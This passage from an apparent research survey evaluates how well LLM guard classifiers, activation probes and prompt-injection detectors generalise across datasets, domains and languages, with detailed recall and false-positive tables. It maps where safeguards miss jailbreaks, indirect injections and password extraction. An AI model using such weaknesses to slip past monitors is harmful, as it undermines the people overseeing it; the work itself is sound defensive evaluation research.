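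The type of attack alone is not enough to predict recall. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but the probe caught 90.8% of those in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench. In each test, the other dataset was in the training data. When Fomin held out both, average recall on the two fell from 71% to 45%. A leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) score can therefore overstate how well a classifier detects a kind of harm that is missing from its training data.

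The single-label datasets account for only part of the gap. On five of the six mixed datasets, accuracy averaged 12.5 points lower under LODO than in cross-validation. Fomin left out the sixth, BIPIA, because 95% of its texts are malicious. With BIPIA included, the average gap is 41.1 points.

Each dataset stands in for a domain in these tests, but datasets also differ in their labelling rules, so part of the drop in scores may come from those rules rather than from unfamiliar text. In Mosscap, a request for a password counts as malicious because a system prompt says the password is secret. A probe that has never seen that kind of task has little basis for classifying the request as an attack. Labels can also conflict when the same prompt appears in several datasets, and a classifier that gives identical text the same verdict will then be wrong about at least one copy. *Gate AI* checks its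 pool for such prompts and describes them as a common problem when combining public benchmarks.

Held-out tests can also understate the loss a company would see on its own traffic if several of the datasets come from similar sources, because leaving one out then makes little difference. Fomin found that 10.5% of texts had an exact duplicate in another dataset. All of these were benign, so they would make the measured false positive rates slightly too low.

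### Do dataset shortcuts explain the gap?

To see what the probes had learned, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features. The one for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are nonzero at any one token. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept, such as role play. A probe trained on these features has a separate weight for each one.

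A shortcut is a feature whose weight depends on having a particular dataset in the training data. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ after training on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight after training without dataset $i$, its coefficient retention is:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Retention is the share of a feature's weight that remains when one dataset is left out of training. For example, a feature whose weight drops from 2.0 to 0.06 has a retention of 3%. One of the important features in the Llama probe had a retention of 3% when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out. Negative retention means the feature switched from indicating an attack to indicating benign text, or the reverse.

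With a cut-off of 0.5, 14 of Llama's 50 features with the largest weights (28%) and 22 of Gemma's (44%) were shortcuts. The cut-off is arbitrary, and Llama's share ranges from 14% to 56% for cut-offs between 0.3 and 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active much more often on malicious than on benign texts, so a developer who checked only that difference would have mistaken them for good signs of an attack.

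Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset each text came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using the autoencoder's features and 89.1% using the raw activations. Random guessing among 18 datasets would be right about 6% of the time.

These results show that shortcuts are available and that the probe gives some of them large weights, but not that shortcuts cause the loss of accuracy. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcuts, average AUROC on the mixed datasets fell only from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features apparently carry the same information, and Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The dataset-naming classifier is even weaker evidence, because datasets differ in their actual content, and even a perfect detector's activations would probably distinguish password requests from office emails.

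A further experiment suggests that information about the dataset is hard to separate from information about attacks. Fomin found the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset and removed them before training the probe. Overall performance fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02. Recall on individual datasets changed much more, rising by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, and falling by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Presumably, some of the information that identifies InjecAgent also helps the probe recognise its texts as attacks.

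*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that probes can rely on how malicious prompts are phrased. The study used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes had been almost perfect on the original prompts, but they still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o reworded those harmless versions, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless on the two datasets tested.

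This test was harder than LODO because Wang and colleagues trained each probe on just one benign and one malicious dataset. Phrasing alone was enough to separate the two, and a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as the probes. On new datasets, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B caught 7.5% to 29% of HarmBench and 15% to 42% of AdvBench. Fomin's probe for the same model, trained on 16 datasets, caught 43% of HarmBench and 91% of AdvBench. The probes differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that varied training data considerably reduces the drop on new datasets without eliminating it.

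### Seven standard fixes

Researchers in other fields have developed methods for making a classifier ignore where its data came from. Fomin tried seven, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last in this table on Gemma-3-27B:

| Method | Change under LODO (points) |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
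| Weight texts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight texts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign texts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of these changes comes close to the 8.4-point gap, although the two aren't strictly comparable because the gap is in AUROC and the changes seem to be in accuracy. The test of class balancing was also weak, because the original probe already balanced the classes. The first method gave unstable results, raising accuracy on BIPIA by 13 points and lowering it on Mosscap by 9. Fomin does not rule out better settings.

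All seven methods rework the same training texts. Their failure says nothing about whether adding new kinds of text would help.

### Llama Guard and Prompt Guard 2 on the same data

Fomin also ran two of Meta's classifiers, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and the larger version of Prompt Guard 2, on the pool. Llama Guard 3 flagged 3.0% of the benign texts and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.4%. For a fair comparison, the table also gives the Llama-3.1-8B probe's recall under LODO at thresholds that match each of these false positive rates.

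| Attack category | Llama Guard 3 | Probe at 3.0% FPR | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe at 0.4% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 97.4% | 63.9% | 36.7% | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 55.6% | 48.5% | 20.4% |
| Indirect injections | 27.4% | 60.4% | 37.3% | 20.5% |
| Password extraction | 15.2% | 54.1% | 100.0% | 11.5% |

Llama Guard's recall is 68.5 points lower on jailbreaks than on plain harmful requests. How much of this gap is a failure depends on what Meta built Llama Guard to do. *GSPR* (2025) describes Llama Guard 3 as identifying violations of 14 predefined safety policies. Asking a chatbot for its password breaks none of the usual content rules, and many indirect injections contain harmless instructions, such as to do an unrelated task. So most of the misses in the last two rows are probably consistent with Llama Guard's own policy.

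Differences between Llama Guard's policy and the dataset labels don't explain the jailbreaks it missed. About two thirds of the texts in the jailbreak category come from WildJailbreak, which typically wraps a harmful request in role play or a similar disguise. Llama Guard's policy covers these requests with or without the disguise. Even if every jailbreak that Llama Guard caught came from WildJailbreak, it would still have missed more than half of the malicious prompts from that dataset.

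Prompt Guard 2's low recall on plain harmful requests is expected, because it is designed to detect attacks on a model's instructions and these requests contain none. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a similar result, with the same classifier reaching an F1 score of only 8.5 on Aegis 2.0, a set of harmful and harmless prompts. Prompt Guard 2's 48.5% recall on jailbreaks, however, is a real weakness, since detecting them is its main purpose.

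The probe also has an advantage over both classifiers because it trained on 16 datasets from the same pool, with the same definition of malicious, while Fomin used the released classifiers as they were. Fomin claims in the paper's introduction that probes lead both classifiers on indirect injections at equal FPR, but the paper's own matched figures put Prompt Guard 2 ahead of the probe, 37.3% to 20.5%. Fomin works for Zenity, a security company, and argues that existing guards are unsuited to protecting AI agents, so these comparisons deserve an independent check, which the public code makes possible.

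### Held-out tests of fine-tuned guards

A probe trains in minutes, but a leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) test of a guard model would require fine-tuning a language model once for every dataset. Nobody appears to have published a full LODO test for a widely used guard model such as Llama Guard. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses a design that needs less compute, with training data from three sources and three fixed test sets from elsewhere. One test set mixes attacks with benign prompts that resemble them.

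The nearest equivalent to LODO for a guard model comes from *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*. It describes LR-Guard, which adds trained components to a frozen copy of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained three versions, each on a single dataset, and tested every version on all three. The table gives F1 scores:

| Training data | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
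|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

On each test set, the versions trained on other datasets score 6 to 15 points lower than the one trained on that dataset. These losses are much smaller than those of Wang and colleagues' probes, which also had very few sources, probably partly because each of these three datasets contains both harmful and harmless prompts, so a classifier can't infer the label by recognising the source. Part of the remaining loss must come from differences in labelling rules, because ToxicChat's are more permissive than Aegis's.

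Other developers have retrained a guard after removing one kind of training data. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that leaving out texts on specialised subjects lowered its guard's F1 score for prompts on those subjects from 93.3 to 85.3. Removing human-written data lowered the F1 score for responses on public benchmarks from 78.5 to 73.9. Removing prompts collected from real users lowered the score by only 1.6 points on the public prompt benchmarks and by almost nothing on the specialised ones. In *WildGuard*, removing adversarial training data lowered the score on adversarial prompts by more than 8.4 points. These losses are moderate, but in each case the guard kept all its other data from the same developers, who presumably applied the same labelling rules throughout.

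*Gate AI* runs a LODO test on a commercial detector. The detector scored far below its average on one dataset, the role-play benchmark ILION-Bench. However, its F1 score on ILION-Bench was only 74.6% even in ordinary cross-validation, compared with an average of 95.7% across all the datasets, so the low LODO score partly reflects the difficulty of the dataset.

The largest comparison of released classifiers concerns prompt injection. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on three benchmarks without retraining them. BIPIA inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers about code. The other two benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, simulate an AI agent that uses tools such as a calendar or a shop's database, and the detector has to screen what the tools return. The table gives recall for five of the detectors, with each threshold set to an FPR of 1%:

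| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

A detector's rank on one benchmark poorly predicted its rank on another. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. Fifteen detectors are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

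PIGuard's training data is public, and Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in it. None contained an attack from BIPIA's official test half. PIGuard's recall was 95.1% on that half and 97.9% on both halves, so testing on differently worded attacks made almost no difference. The test attacks came from the same generator and were inserted into the same kinds of documents. On AgentDojo, PIGuard's recall was 2%, whereas a developer relying on BIPIA's official split would have expected more than 90%.

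Liu argues that a detector's performance depends more on whether an input's form resembles its training inputs than on whether it was trained on the same attack. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had trained on and 55.8% of the others. Only nine attacks were new to it, so training on an attack could still help slightly. Horizon-Labs fits Liu's explanation better. Its developers trained it on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, and it scored highest on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no overlap between its training data and either benchmark. Most of the other detectors' training data is secret, so nobody can check the argument for them.

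None of these tests involves an attacker who adapts to the classifier, so Liu treats the recall figures as upper bounds. Fomin warns that a small LODO gap is not evidence that a classifier resists deliberate evasion. Even without an adaptive attacker, newly written prompts can be harder to classify than published ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found this for every guard it tested.

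Testing on a new data source doesn't always lower scores. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector for one type of injection, trained on Enron emails and tested on other collections, including government reports. On 100-word excerpts, its AUROC was at least 0.9996 on every new collection. This test changed the documents around the attack but kept the same type of attack. LODO usually changes both, along with the labelling rules.

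## How do error rates change with the subject and source of the text?

Leave-one-dataset-out tests require retraining the classifier, so it is easier to test a released guard model by running it unchanged on several datasets and comparing its error rates. Liu and colleagues did this in 2024 as part of their calibration study. Their figures for Llama Guard 3, then Meta's newest guard, are dated, but they give the false positive and false negative rates separately for each dataset, which many later comparisons don't.

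### One guard on eleven test sets

| Dataset | Text judged | Harmful / benign items | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | prompts | 100 / 0 | 1.0% | n/a |
| HarmBench | prompts | 239 / 0 | 2.1% | n/a |
| XSTest | prompts | 200 / 250 | 18.0% | 2.8% |
| OpenAI moderation set | prompts | 522 / 1,158 | 21.5% | 9.2% |
| WildGuardTest | prompts | 754 / 971 | 34.9% | 4.4% |
| Aegis | prompts | 233 / 126 | 43.3% | 2.4% |
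| ToxicChat | prompts | 362 / 2,491 | 50.0% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench | responses | 270 / 326 | 3.7% | 35.3% |
| WildGuardTest | responses | 285 / 1,440 | 35.6% | 3.5% |
| SafeRLHF | responses | 1,000 / 1,000 | 35.8% | 17.7% |
| BeaverTails | responses | 1,106 / 894 | 46.0% | 4.0% |

On prompts, the FNR ranges from 1% to 50%, while the FPR stays between 2.4% and 9.2%. The position of the threshold probably explains much of the difference. In a hypothetical example, a guard's raw scores (the "unsafe" logit minus the "safe" logit) follow bell curves of equal width for benign and harmful prompts. The threshold is two standard deviations above the benign average and half a standard deviation below the harmful average, so the FPR is 2.3% and the FNR is 31%. If the wording of a new dataset lowers every score by half a standard deviation, the FPR falls to 0.6% and the FNR rises to 50%. If it raises every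 score by the same amount, the FPR rises to 6.7% and the FNR falls to 16%. The same shift moves many more harmful prompts than benign ones across the threshold because the threshold is near the middle of the harmful scores but in the thin tail of the benign ones.

The harmful prompts also differ more between datasets than the benign ones do. SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench contain blunt requests written to be harmful, while ToxicChat contains messages that real users typed into an online chatbot demo. The datasets use different labelling rules too.

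Even a small change in FPR, measured in percentage points, can have a large effect for an operator. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful. Going from the lowest FPR in the table's prompt rows to the highest would add about 670 wrongly flagged prompts, while going from an FNR of 21.5% to 50% would let through about 28 more harmful ones.

The HarmBench responses reverse the pattern, with few misses and an FPR of 35.3%. Every response in that set follows a harmful request, so the benign ones are mostly refusals and failed answers. Liu and colleagues found a likely cause, which is that the prompt affects Llama Guard 3's output even when its task is to classify the response. They gave it a blank response, which can't be harmful, after 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts. The average probability of "safe" was 62.9% after the safe prompts and 16.4% after the unsafe ones.

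Progress between versions also depended on the dataset. From the first Llama Guard to the third, the FNR fell from 49.8% to 2.1% on HarmBench prompts, but only from 53.0% to 50.0% on ToxicChat. Part of the HarmBench gain may come from a wider policy, because HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text and the first Llama Guard had no category for intellectual property.

### Newer guards

For newer models, the closest equivalent is a set of F1 scores on responses in *RealGuard* (2026):

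| Guard | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 84.8 | 44.9 | 67.7 | 90.4 | 70.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 81.9 | 43.7 | 69.8 | 89.0 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 87.1 | 70.9 | 86.5 | 92.1 | 79.3 |

Llama Guard 4's scores vary across datasets as much as its predecessor's, with a 45-point gap between its best and worst datasets. Qwen3Guard's gap is 21 points. Some of this variation may come from the datasets' different shares of harmful items.

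Tests that share a dataset name can still differ in content. Liu and colleagues' error rates for Llama Guard 3 imply F1 scores of about 81 on HarmBench responses, 69 on BeaverTails and 71 on WildGuardTest, all within about four points of the scores above. For SafeRLHF they imply about 71, 26 points higher than in *RealGuard*. The two teams presumably used different samples or labels.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard follows the same pattern as Llama Guard 3 did on prompts. Its recall was 25% in Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, with an FPR of about 7%, and 68% in *CourtGuard*'s (2026) pooled results over eight other datasets, with an FPR of 8%. *AprielGuard* (2025) notes that gpt-oss-safeguard comes without a default policy, so testers must supply their own. The 43-point difference in recall may therefore come from different policies as well as different texts.

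### Error rates by domain in GuardSet-X

Most publicly available safety datasets mix many subjects. *GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark first called PolyGuard, has separate test sets for eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation.

The benchmark draws on more than 150 policy documents, such as platform rules, guidance from bar associations and the EU AI Act. A software agent collected the documents, and GPT-4o extracted over 1,000 rules and grouped them into more than 400 risk categories. Language models with weak safety training then wrote texts that broke each rule. A model made the benign items by rewriting each unsafe text with as few changes as possible, keeping the sensitive subject but making the purpose clearly harmless. For example, a request to forge a court filing might become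 a request to explain how clerks recognise a forged one. The benchmark has over 100,000 items, including statements, questions, instructions and conversations.

This design makes the test hard, since a guard that reacts to alarming words will flag both versions. The labels also depend on the rewriting model having removed the harm. If a rewrite still contains some harm and a guard correctly flags it, the flag would count as a false positive.

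Kang and colleagues tested nineteen systems, including several versions of Llama Guard and four commercial moderation APIs. Their main results give F1 and recall for each domain but not the FPR. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe items and recall $R$, it can be worked out from the other two:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{2R}{F_1} - 1 - R$$

For Llama Guard 4 in law, a recall of 65.8% and an F1 of 56.6% give an FPR of about 67%. The appendix reports 59% to 88% for five separate legal sources, so the estimate is reasonable there. It is rougher in cybersecurity, where one guard gets an impossible value above 100%, probably because the published scores are averages over categories. Each cell gives recall first and then the estimated FPR:

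| Guard | Cybersecurity | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 86% / 10% | 87% / 92% | 83% / 74% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 70% / 1% | 49% / 73% | 49% / 49% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% / 6% | 66% / 67% | 61% / 47% |
| WildGuard | 86% / 29% | 64% / 3% | 77% / 1% |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 90% / 22% | 74% / 11% | 86% / 4% |
| Aegis Defensive | 81% / 8% | 36% / 3% | 61% / 1% |

Eighteen of the nineteen systems had higher recall in cybersecurity than in law. Malware and phishing are standard subjects in safety datasets, while fabricated evidence and fraudulent court filings are much rarer. But a guard that does well on one technical subject can do badly on a related one. Llama Guard 3 caught 70% of unsafe items in cybersecurity but only 7.5% in code generation, where the harm can be an insecure programming pattern in an ordinary-looking task.

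The three Llama Guard models in the table flagged safe legal items more often than unsafe ones. A plausible cause is their policy category for specialised advice, which covers legal, financial and medical advice, so a harmless question about court procedure may fall under it. The first Llama Guard had no such category and flagged almost none of the safe legal items. Anyone who repeats the test could test this explanation by checking whether the output for flagged safe items lists that category.

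Other systems flagged almost nothing in law or finance. The 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma and OpenAI's older text-only moderation model caught no unsafe items in either subject, and the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma caught 1.5% in law and 1.0% in finance. Their FPRs in law were zero, but a system that rarely flags anything will have a low FPR even if it can't tell safe text from unsafe text.

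F1 scores don't show these differences. On balanced data, a coin toss has an F1 of 50%, and a program that flags everything has an F1 of 67%, higher than fifteen of the nineteen systems achieved in law. Kang and colleagues found that the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the 8-billion-parameter version, 48.5% against 42.3%, and took this as a sign that smaller guards can be more effective. But the smaller model did about as well as a coin toss. Its recall was between 44% and 53% in every domain, and it flagged 34% to 63% of the safe items from the five legal sources.

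Error rates also depend on the format of the text. Kang and colleagues also ran the guards on conversations, in which a language model's answer follows the request. In cybersecurity, 13 of the 14 guards they compared had higher F1 scores on conversations than on single requests. In law, the results were mixed. On items based on American Bar Association guidance, adding the answer lowered Granite Guardian 3B's recall from 70% to 3%. It raised Aegis Defensive's recall from 32% to 67%, but also raised its FPR from 1% to 54%.

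The choice of benign text has an even larger effect on the FPR. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 flagged, on average, fewer than 0.1% of ordinary maths problems, programming tasks and general questions. The same guard flagged 2.4% to 9.2% of the benign prompts in Liu and colleagues' datasets and 63% to 83% of GuardSet-X's safe items from the five legal sources. A company whose users mostly ask for help with code could expect an FPR near 0.1%, while a legal help desk could see one much closer to the 63% to 83% range.

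### Documented failures of deployed chatbots

GuardSet-X consists of generated text. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, instead collected conversations in which a deployed chatbot had embarrassed or harmed the company running it. They reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and kept 68 for which the conversation, or a large part of it, was public. For each one they made a corrected version, in which GPT-4o redrafted the chatbot's replies and a person edited them. They then ran ten moderation systems on both sets:

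| System | Unsafe flagged (of 68) | Corrected flagged (of 68) | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 | 76% | 51% |
| LangChain evaluator | 47 | 8 | 69% | 12% |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 | 56% | 49% |
| Granite Guardian | 34 | 17 | 50% | 25% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 | 49% | 1% |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 | 43% | 18% |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 | 19 | 43% | 28% |
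| ShieldGemma | 24 | 12 | 35% | 18% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 | 12% | 0% |
| Perspective | 7 | 0 | 10% | 0% |

The false positive rates (FPRs) here are calculated from the published counts, because the paper's FPR column divides false positives by all flagged conversations instead of all safe ones, which gives 1 minus precision. For LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit that combines several detectors, the column shows 40% instead of 51%.

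The rates are imprecise because each set has only 68 conversations. OpenAI's recall of 12% has a 95% interval of 6% to 22%, and its FPR of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Le Jeune and colleagues themselves warn against treating RealHarm as a quantitative benchmark.

For systems that can't process a whole conversation, such as those from OpenAI, Azure and Perspective, the two rates also come from different inputs. In the unsafe set, a flag on any message counted as a detection, including the user's, so a system could get credit for flagging a rude user while missing the chatbot's mistake. In the corrected set, the researchers checked only the chatbot's messages.

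Many of the misses are failures that content moderation was never meant to catch. Misinformation accounts for more than a third of the incidents. In one, Meta's BlenderBot called a Dutch politician a terrorist. A classifier given only the conversation cannot determine that the claim is false. Other failures include unauthorised promises to customers and criticism of the chatbot's own company, which are a problem for the business but break no ordinary content policy.

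### Moderation APIs

GuardSet-X gives the most detailed results by domain for moderation APIs. These are recall figures from 2025:

| Service | Messaging | Human resources | Finance | Law | Education | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, older text model | 7% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI, omni-moderation | 15% | 6% | 9% | 5% | 4% | 0.1% | 47% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 13% | 3% | 0% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
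| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 28% | 43% | 53% | 33% | 44% | 37% | 80% |

The older OpenAI model is of historical interest only. Its successor added categories for advice on illegal acts, which probably explains most of the rise in cybersecurity recall from 0.4% to 47%. Adding categories can raise measured recall even if the classifier gets no better at the ones it already had.

Amazon's service caught far more unsafe items than the other three, but it also flagged between 4% and 15% of the safe items from the five legal sources. Azure flagged none of these, and OpenAI's newer model flagged 1% to 4%.

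Azure's recall was 49% on RealHarm but close to zero in most GuardSet-X domains. Two features of the RealHarm test may explain the gap. Le Jeune and colleagues also switched on Prompt Shield, Microsoft's separate detector for attacks on a model's instructions, and counted its flags. The RealHarm incidents also include openly toxic replies, which content filters are built to catch. All these figures describe the services as they were in 2025.

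### Did the classifier fail, or did its policy not cover the text?

Published scores can be hard to compare across subjects because a guard's policy may not cover all of them. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, ran four older guards on the same items from six benchmarks, about 100 harmful and 100 benign from each. ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of the harmful items and Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%. Hu points out that ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm and that the model missed most of the harms in BeaverTails, which has fourteen categories. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) found that a 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma flagged 6% of English prompts asking for misinformation, a subject outside those four types.

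Yet in *TRACE* (2026), which tested eighteen guards on the prompts, reasoning and answers of reasoning models, the ShieldGemma models had the opposite problem, with a much higher FPR than FNR. The test set-up may be part of the reason. ShieldGemma checks a text against one policy at a time, which is why Liu and colleagues left it out of their study. Testers have to choose which policies to run and how to combine the answers, and flagging a text whenever any check finds a violation will raise both recall and the FPR.

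Relabelling the test items under the guard's own policy would separate the two explanations. Reviewers read the guard's published policy and decide for every item whether it breaks that policy, without seeing the dataset's label or the guard's verdict. They need to include the items that the guard got right, because rechecking only the apparent errors can only make the guard look better. Suppose that a dataset has 200 harmful items and the guard misses half of them:

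| | Guard's policy covers it | Guard's policy doesn't cover it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 96 | 4 | 100 |
| Missed | 24 | 76 | 100 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The false negative rate is 50% under the dataset's labels and 20% under the guard's own policy. Under that policy, the 24 misses in the first column are errors, the other 76 misses are correct decisions, and the four flags in the second column are false positives. A company that needs to block text like those 76 items would have to change the policy or choose another guard. The same check on benign items would show how many of Llama Guard's flags on legal questions were correct under its rule on specialised advice.

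Hu's label audit comes close to this procedure. Two language models from different companies relabelled 150 items without seeing the original labels. Their agreement with those labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.89 and 0.87 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). However, the models applied the source benchmarks' policies, so the audit supports the labels but doesn't show which items a particular guard's policy covers. Hu partly addressed this by leaving a seventh benchmark, on everyday moral judgements, out of the comparison of guards.

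GuardSet-X would take relatively little work to relabel. Each unsafe item was written to break one known rule, so reviewers could first compare about 1,000 rules with the guard's policy instead of reading 100,000 items. They would still need to read a sample, since an item written to break a rule outside the policy may also break one the policy covers.

Even without relabelling, simple arithmetic shows how much a policy mismatch would have to explain. OpenAI's service caught 8 of the 68 RealHarm failures. For its FNR on covered items to be 20% or lower, its policy could cover at most 10 of the 68, leaving at least 58 uncovered. Misinformation makes up only somewhat more than a third of incidents, so other uncovered kinds of failure would have to account for the rest.

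Another approach is to give the classifier the dataset's policy. Le Jeune and colleagues did this with three general-purpose models, using a prompt in Llama Guard's format that listed RealHarm's ten hazard categories. GPT-4o flagged 61 of the 68 unsafe conversations and 5 of the corrected ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 60 unsafe conversations and 3 corrected ones. The policy was not these models' only advantage, because they also read the whole conversation at once, and the categories came from the same incidents as the test. Running one guard twice on the same inputs, first with its default categories and then with RealHarm's, would better isolate the policy's effect. Llama Guard accepts rewritten categories, but a policy unlike those in its training data is itself an unfamiliar input, which could cause some of the remaining errors.

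## How well do guard classifiers work outside English?

Testing a guard classifier on translated prompts is cleaner than testing it on new subjects, because the same prompt can appear in English and in Thai with the same label. On translated tests, a guard trained on many languages can do almost as well in French or Italian as in English. Performance drops much more in several African languages, in Hindi written in Latin letters, and on content that is harmful only under local rules.

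### Why a guard can score lower in another language

One cause of weaker performance outside English is a shortage of text in the language, either in the underlying language model's general training data or in the labelled safety data. Another is tokenisation. A model's vocabulary of tokens covers some languages much better than others, so a word that is one token in English may be split into several fragments in another language. Each fragment carries less meaning, and the text reaches a guard's length limit sooner.

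The benchmark can also be faulty. If a translator turns "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", a guard is right to allow the translated prompt, but the benchmark counts this as a miss. Finally, a guard that processes the language perfectly may still miss a harm that its English-language policy doesn't describe.

An F1 score in the new language reflects all of these causes together. To separate them, an evaluator can translate locally written texts into English, which changes the language but keeps the local content. Bansal and Mishra (2025) report such a test in *CREST*. Their larger guard has an F1 score of 81.8 on IndicSafe, a set of texts from India with local safety labels, and 84.9 on an English translation of it. The three-point gap roughly measures how much the language lowers the score when the subject matter stays the same.

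### Multilingual claims and tests

PolyGuard is a guard model for 17 languages, described in *PolyGuard* (2025), and has no connection with the GuardSet-X benchmark that once had the same name. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, tested PolyGuard on existing multilingual benchmarks, along with Qwen3Guard (119 claimed languages), the English-optimised Llama Guard 4 and other guards. These are F1 scores pooled over languages:

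| Guard | PolyGuardPrompts, prompts | PolyGuardPrompts, responses | MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 73 | 63 | 63 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 66 | 49 | 57 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85 | 71 | 77 |
| PolyGuard (Qwen version) | 89 | 57 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 86 | 75 | 80 |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 62 | 60 | 66 |

Llama Guard 4 scored lower than its predecessor on seven of the eight multilingual test sets. Language may not be the reason, since Llama Guard 4 also scored slightly lower on four of the five English response sets in *RealGuard*. PolyGuard has an advantage on PolyGuardPrompts because its developers built that test alongside its training data.

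MultiJail contains only prompts meant to be harmful, so F1 depends only on recall ($R$). Solving $F_1 = 2R/(1+R)$ for recall shows that Llama Guard 4 caught about 40% of the prompts and Qwen3Guard 63%. Neither figure measures how often these guards block harmless prompts in the same languages.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports both false negatives and false positives on PolyGuardPrompts, which has 29,053 responses in 17 languages, 16.6% of them unsafe. A small guard trained only on PolyGuard's data missed 1,531 unsafe responses (about 32%) and wrongly flagged 1,999 safe ones (about 8%). After further training, it missed 360 (7%) and wrongly flagged 1,482 (6%). However, the developers generated the extra training data from failures on this benchmark, so the improvement may be smaller on other text.

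### What translation does to a test

In *WildGuardTestJP*, Kavumba, Bertolissi and colleagues translated WildGuard's 1,725 English test items into Japanese. They found that many language models refused to translate harmful prompts, apparently treating a request to translate as a request to help. Dropping the refused items from a benchmark removes its most harmful ones and makes it easier.

The researchers translated the texts with a model that refused none of them, and had it criticise and revise each translation. A second model graded the results and found 71 prompts and 111 responses badly translated, about 5% of all texts. Three other models retranslated these, but eleven texts kept their original translation because none of the new ones was good enough. Two other models tried as graders rated nearly every translation as correct, but a manual check showed that they had missed errors.

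Seven people then labelled 200 of the Japanese items. Their labels matched the English ones on 79.5% of prompts and 87.5% of responses. WildGuard's annotators disagreed about the English originals to a similar degree, so translation didn't necessarily cause the mismatches. With this much disagreement over labels, a gap of one or two points between the best guards is little evidence that one is better than another.

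| Guard | F1, adversarial prompts | F1, plain prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 36.6 | 53.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 45.8 | 81.2 |
| WildGuard | 72.7 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 82.6 | 92.3 |
| PolyGuard | 84.5 | 91.9 |
| Llama 3 fine-tuned on translated WildGuard data | 84.6 | 91.8 |

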